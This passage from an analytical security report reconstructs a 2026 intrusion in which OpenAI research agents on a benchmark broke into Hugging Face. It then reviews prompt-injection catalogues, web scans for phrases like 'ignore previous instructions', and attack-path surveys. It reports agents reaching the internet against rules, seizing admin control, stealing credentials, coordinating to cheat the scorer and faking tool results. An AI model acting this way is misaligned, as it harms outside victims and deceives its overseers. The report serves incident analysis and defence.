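Part of the attack path existed in Hugging Face's configuration before the agents got in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error had given one shared credential administrator rights over several groups of servers. A permission graph that included this credential would have shown that anyone who could read it could control all of those servers. It wouldn't have shown the flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing that let the agents in.

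### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the discovery of the compromise to a monitoring system in which language models sort security signals. Only several signals taken together revealed it.

Summaries of the later timeline differ on why this took so long. According to noze, the signals existed but nothing combined them during the attack. Hatagale writes that the software did combine them, but didn't rate the alert as severe enough to page the on-call staff. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's account better, because one of the listed repairs was to make severe signals page someone within minutes on any day of the week, and the agents had broken in on a Saturday. If Hatagale is right, the evidence was combined in time, but the company still lost hours or days because nobody acted on it.

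The individual signals were weak. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, says that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Most of the agents' actions failed, and Hatagale counts only 56 that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that its staff had to correlate thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes.

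Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack. Its staff first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished the job in hours, when they would have expected it to take days. The attacking agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple text search found only a quarter of the secrets that the full analysis recovered.

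Hugging Face says this analysis separated real damage from decoys, but its disclosure gives no error rate. According to Lee, leftover benchmark code looked exactly like real malware, so the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The rebuild made the servers safe but did not establish which traces were real.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it could not identify the model behind it. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely available model without safeguards. The main attacker was in fact an unreleased research model running on OpenAI's infrastructure.

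OpenAI didn't know this either. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment started a separate investigation.
3. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion.
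4. Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account had appeared in its own investigation.
5. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were involved.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives much the same account of the discovery, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

The credentials, the server name and the storage account linked the two companies' records. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, since another attacker could have obtained some of them. An unrelated attack would be much less likely to also involve an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

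Hugging Face and OpenAI both had relevant evidence earlier. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents' requests to Hugging Face on 10 July had failed because they came from an OpenAI server and looked like automated traffic. These failures would have meant little at the time, since OpenAI was a customer and presumably sent many legitimate requests. OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed attacking Hugging Face by name, but it had concentrated its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding work, and this was a research test.

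### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's report describes several warnings before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

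On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded that service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board in early July, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Hugging Face may have had a similar problem a week later, when its software combined the signals but didn't page anyone.

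OpenAI is almost the only source for these warnings. Wijk and colleagues mention the July outage and the restart, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and any assessment of the company's response. The warnings OpenAI reports are credible because it has little reason to invent ones that its own staff missed, but it is harder to know whether there were others.

### How well the accounts agree

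The accounts agree on the order of the main events inside Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of a server's secrets to 04:38 on 11 July and the first command on a server to 16:07. Wijk and colleagues put these events at about 04:40 and 16:00, but they worked from OpenAI's data and relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The agreement between the accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

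The accounts differ on some details. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full control of the launchpad from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI first confirms such control at 11:34. OpenAI says an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues, describing the same discovery at almost the same minute, report two working credentials. Neither difference changes the order of the stages, but both are reasons to treat precise times and counts with caution.

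The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. This fits the customer data they accessed, which consisted of five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, a check OpenAI had not set up.

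The agents' reasoning is more direct evidence of motive than the files they took, but it may not reflect what caused their actions. There was far too much of it for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The researchers noticed no lies but say they might have missed some.

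Some of the records were also false. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the logs accurately recorded what each tool returned, even when an agent had made the tool return something false. An investigator who relied on such a log would still be misled about which command had run.

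OpenAI's control over the records also affected what outsiders could establish. It supplied the transcripts and messages, set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that, when editing the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers.

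According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code. But OpenAI reports that agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change on a branch that later disappeared. Both findings can be true if the review looked only at what remained. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly warns that finding no unauthorised software release doesn't mean that nobody had the access to make one.

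Hugging Face's logs alone could also have been misleading about how the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 on 12 July. They don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, a drop that could be mistaken for the effect of Hugging Face's defences. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

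### Hindsight and frequency

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the attack looked like. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters when a test launches tens of thousands of agents. And a page helps only if staff act on it, and those who handled the 27 June alert let the run continue.

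Elastic, a security vendor, makes a similar claim, matching each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already sold. The match shows that the rules cover these kinds of behaviour, not that an analyst would have picked out the alerts in time. As a fairer test, Hatagale proposes replaying the recorded actions and noting which one first triggers each control. The same control should then be run on an ordinary day's data processing to see whether it triggers there too.

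The investigation's rates come from an unusual experiment. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A company's helpdesk agent would not normally have an impossible task or hundreds of other agents urging it to cheat, and it would probably have more safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the software and instructions it uses for its commercial coding agent cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level.

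These cases also cannot show how often such attacks happen, because they are known only through the researchers and companies that chose to publish them. OpenAI's report also describes agents using leaked Hugging Face credentials in May to create content on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July attack, and outsiders might never have heard about it without the July investigation.

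## What catalogues, field measurements and surveys show

Catalogues of known attacks, searches of the web for planted instructions, and surveys of security staff cover more cases than incident investigations do.

### A catalogue of 36 attacks

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, analysed 36 attacks on AI systems dating from February 2023 to January 2026. They use "promptware" to mean prompts that work like malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

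1. Initial access: hostile text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks for data and tools that the attack could use.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive to affect later sessions.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to another agent, user, application or device.
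7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data.

Attacks can skip stages and still do great harm. In the helpdesk theft, an attacker might need only the first and last stages to take every customer record.

The table shows how the cases changed over time.

| Period | Cases | With persistence | With lateral movement | With four or more stages | Average number of stages |
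|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 3.95 |

These figures come from the paper's case-by-case table. The paper's text gives five cases of persistence in 2024 in one passage and six in another. Only two of the 36 attacks included command and control, one included reconnaissance, and none had more than five stages.

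Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" but give no rule for choosing them, and they don't report whether different people would assign the same stages to the same attack. One security researcher, Johann Rehberger, produced 12 of the 36 cases. Three more came from Ben Nassi, a co-author of the catalogue, and those three make up a third of the five-stage cases.

The catalogue mixes researchers' demonstrations with attacks on real victims and doesn't label which is which. EchoLeak, for example, counts as a four-stage attack although it has no known victim. According to the text, the only case with a real financial loss is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, a participant in a public contest to trick the agent talked it into handing over $47,000. The paper also mentions a theft of about $100,000 from a trading bot called aixbt, but doesn't include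 it among the 36 cases. According to the headline of one news report it cites, the thief had gained access to the bot's dashboard, which would not require prompt injection.

### Whether attacks have become longer

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks used to have two or three stages and now routinely have four or more. Most of that increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. Since 2024, the average has risen by only 0.2 stages.

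The increase could also reflect what researchers were looking for. Once someone has shown that an injected instruction can steal data, another researcher needs something new to publish, such as an attack that survives in memory or spreads between agents. The attacks reported by one researcher, Rehberger, also got longer. His one case from 2023 had three stages, his five from 2024 averaged 3.8, and his six since then averaged 4.0. The trend therefore isn't due only to new people joining the field, but Rehberger may also have started looking for longer attacks.

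The products also changed. Some chatbots gained long-term memory, where an attacker can plant instructions, and coding agents that can run commands allow attacks that a simple chatbot doesn't. Brodt and colleagues link the wider range of attacks to these growing capabilities. To that extent, more long attack paths became possible, whether or not criminals used them.

The counts also depend on how the stages are defined. In nine of the 17 cases of persistence, hostile text stays in a place the AI system searches, such as a mailbox or shared document, where the system may find it again later. By this standard, an old ticket in the helpdesk queue could count as persistence even if the agent saved nothing. Without those nine, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17. Lateral movement is also defined broadly and includes an attack in which a calendar invitation made Google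 Assistant open Zoom on the victim's own phone.

The catalogue is good evidence that researchers can now build attacks with more stages than those they published in 2023. It contains too few attacks on actual victims to show whether real attackers are also using more stages.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers can search public web pages for attacks that nobody has reported. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, checking 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from harmless pages, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the results. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

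Website operators had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites. The most common template instructed the AI to return random numbers. Others instructed it not to reuse the site's content, or to include a particular word that would reveal the reply was written by an AI. Khodayari and colleagues also searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to obtain data, and nine of those were aimed at the AI's standing instructions.

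Only 220 of the injections from Common Crawl were in comments and other user posts, the closest match to a stranger's support ticket. The archive doesn't include companies' ticket queues or inboxes, so the low count is weak evidence about the risk to a helpdesk. A hostile site could also show its instructions only to AI agents, in which case the archive's crawler would miss them.

In April 2026, Google reported a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of the matches, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. One injection was meant to send agents to a page of endless text. A small number of injections were written to steal data, and some to delete the files on a user's computer, but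 Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. One page in 124,000 is a very small share, so Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* overstates the findings when it describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

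In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 examples of injections from its monitoring data. It classed 14.2% of all the injections it found as attempts to destroy data, whereas Khodayari and colleagues put only about 1% of theirs in the category that covers destructive commands. The figures are hard to reconcile because Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined or over what period. The two groups may also have used different definitions or looked at different kinds of site.

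Unit 42 rates severity by the action the injected text is meant to trigger. A hidden comment instructing an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no agent that reads the page has access to a database. Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for military glasses, on a page with 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 says attackers are actively using prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking agent in actual use.

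Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections on live websites in April 2026, according to Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani presents them as a threat to agents that summarise pages, index content or process payments. The attackers' aims included committing fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Sewani told the magazine that an AI that can only summarise pages is low-risk.

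Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler look more like organised crime than pranks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that attackers disguised a payment scam as software documentation in one and impersonated a cryptocurrency service in the other. In both, they manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise the most alarming examples.

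### Whether any AI obeyed

An injection on a web page is evidence that someone attempted the first step of an attack. It doesn't show that an agent read the page, followed the instructions or had access to anything valuable. Google found such injections but reports no case of an agent obeying one.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would follow 100 of the injections they had found. They asked each model to summarise the pages containing the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 attempts (1.6%). In six cases, a model recognised the injection and still followed it.

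Small models did worst, obeying the injections 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Many of the injections were hidden from human visitors, and converting the page to plain text removes the signs that they were hidden. When models received the raw page data, they obeyed only 0.2% of the time. However, about a quarter of those attempts failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the low rate partly reflects failures to read the page.

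The models were tested only on writing summaries, so a model that followed an injected instruction could produce a strange summary but couldn't email anyone's records. The rates are also lower than in some laboratory tests of prompt injection, where attackers tailor their text to a particular task and put in more effort than most of the website operators did.

### Surveys of attack-path tools

SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound's commercial version, paid the research firm Omdia to survey large organisations about tools for finding attack paths through identities. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 518 security and IT decision-makers. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity Attack Path Management 2026* (2026), published in April, covers 541 decision-makers at organisations with at least 10,000 employees. Both surveys covered the United States,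 Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia.

The share of respondents who said they had "fully implemented" an identity-based attack-path tool rose from 21% in the first survey, in January 2025, to 35% in the second. But the share using automated tools to discover attack paths barely changed, from 53% to 54%. In the first survey, 48% also chose attack-path tools from a list of products they used to protect their directories, so adoption was 21%, 48% or 53%, depending on the question. The rise to 35% may mean that companies finished setting up tools they already had.

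Even a fully implemented tool doesn't guarantee visibility into who has which privileges. In the second survey, 38% of respondents said they lacked this visibility, up from 20% in the first. Respondents may have noticed more gaps because their tools had improved, or the two groups of respondents may have differed.

SpecterOps also reports that, among organisations that had implemented a tool, the share continuously checking attack paths rose from 16% to 39%. The first survey included 109 such organisations, so the 16% represents about 17 respondents.

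The first survey comes closest to measuring attacks themselves. In it, 12% of respondents said their organisation had experienced lateral movement in the past year. But 46% said they had difficulty detecting lateral movement or privilege escalation, so some organisations may have missed it. The question about incidents covered all intrusions, whether or not an AI agent was involved. SpecterOps acknowledges that its second survey doesn't prove that AI is already the main cause of identity risk.

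Neither report gives a figure for how many companies can trace an agent's action to the person responsible. A yes-or-no question wouldn't settle this. The helpdesk company might answer yes because its database log names the builder, although the builder never asked for the 12,000 records. Researchers would learn more by giving respondents one action from their own logs and asking them to show who or what caused it.

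### How often attackers use possible paths

The catalogue shows which attacks people have built, the web searches show what people have attempted, and the surveys show what companies say they can see. None of them measures how often attackers use possible attack paths in real deployments.

Multiplying the published rates would not fill that gap. With an injection on one page in 124,000 and models obeying 1.6% of the time, an AI that read pages at random would obey about one injection per 8 million pages. But agents don't read pages at random, and attackers can push hostile pages up the search results. Most of the injections asked for nonsense or tried to protect a site's content, so obeying them would rarely expose data. An attacker who wants the helpdesk's customer records can put an injection in a support ticket instead of on a web page.

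To measure how often attackers complete possible attack paths, researchers would need a group of companies whose paths are already recorded and whose logs can reveal a completed attack. If attackers completed 3 of 1,000 such paths in a year, the rate would be 0.3%. A catalogue might include some of those three but would omit the other 997, because companies rarely publish accounts of paths that nobody used.
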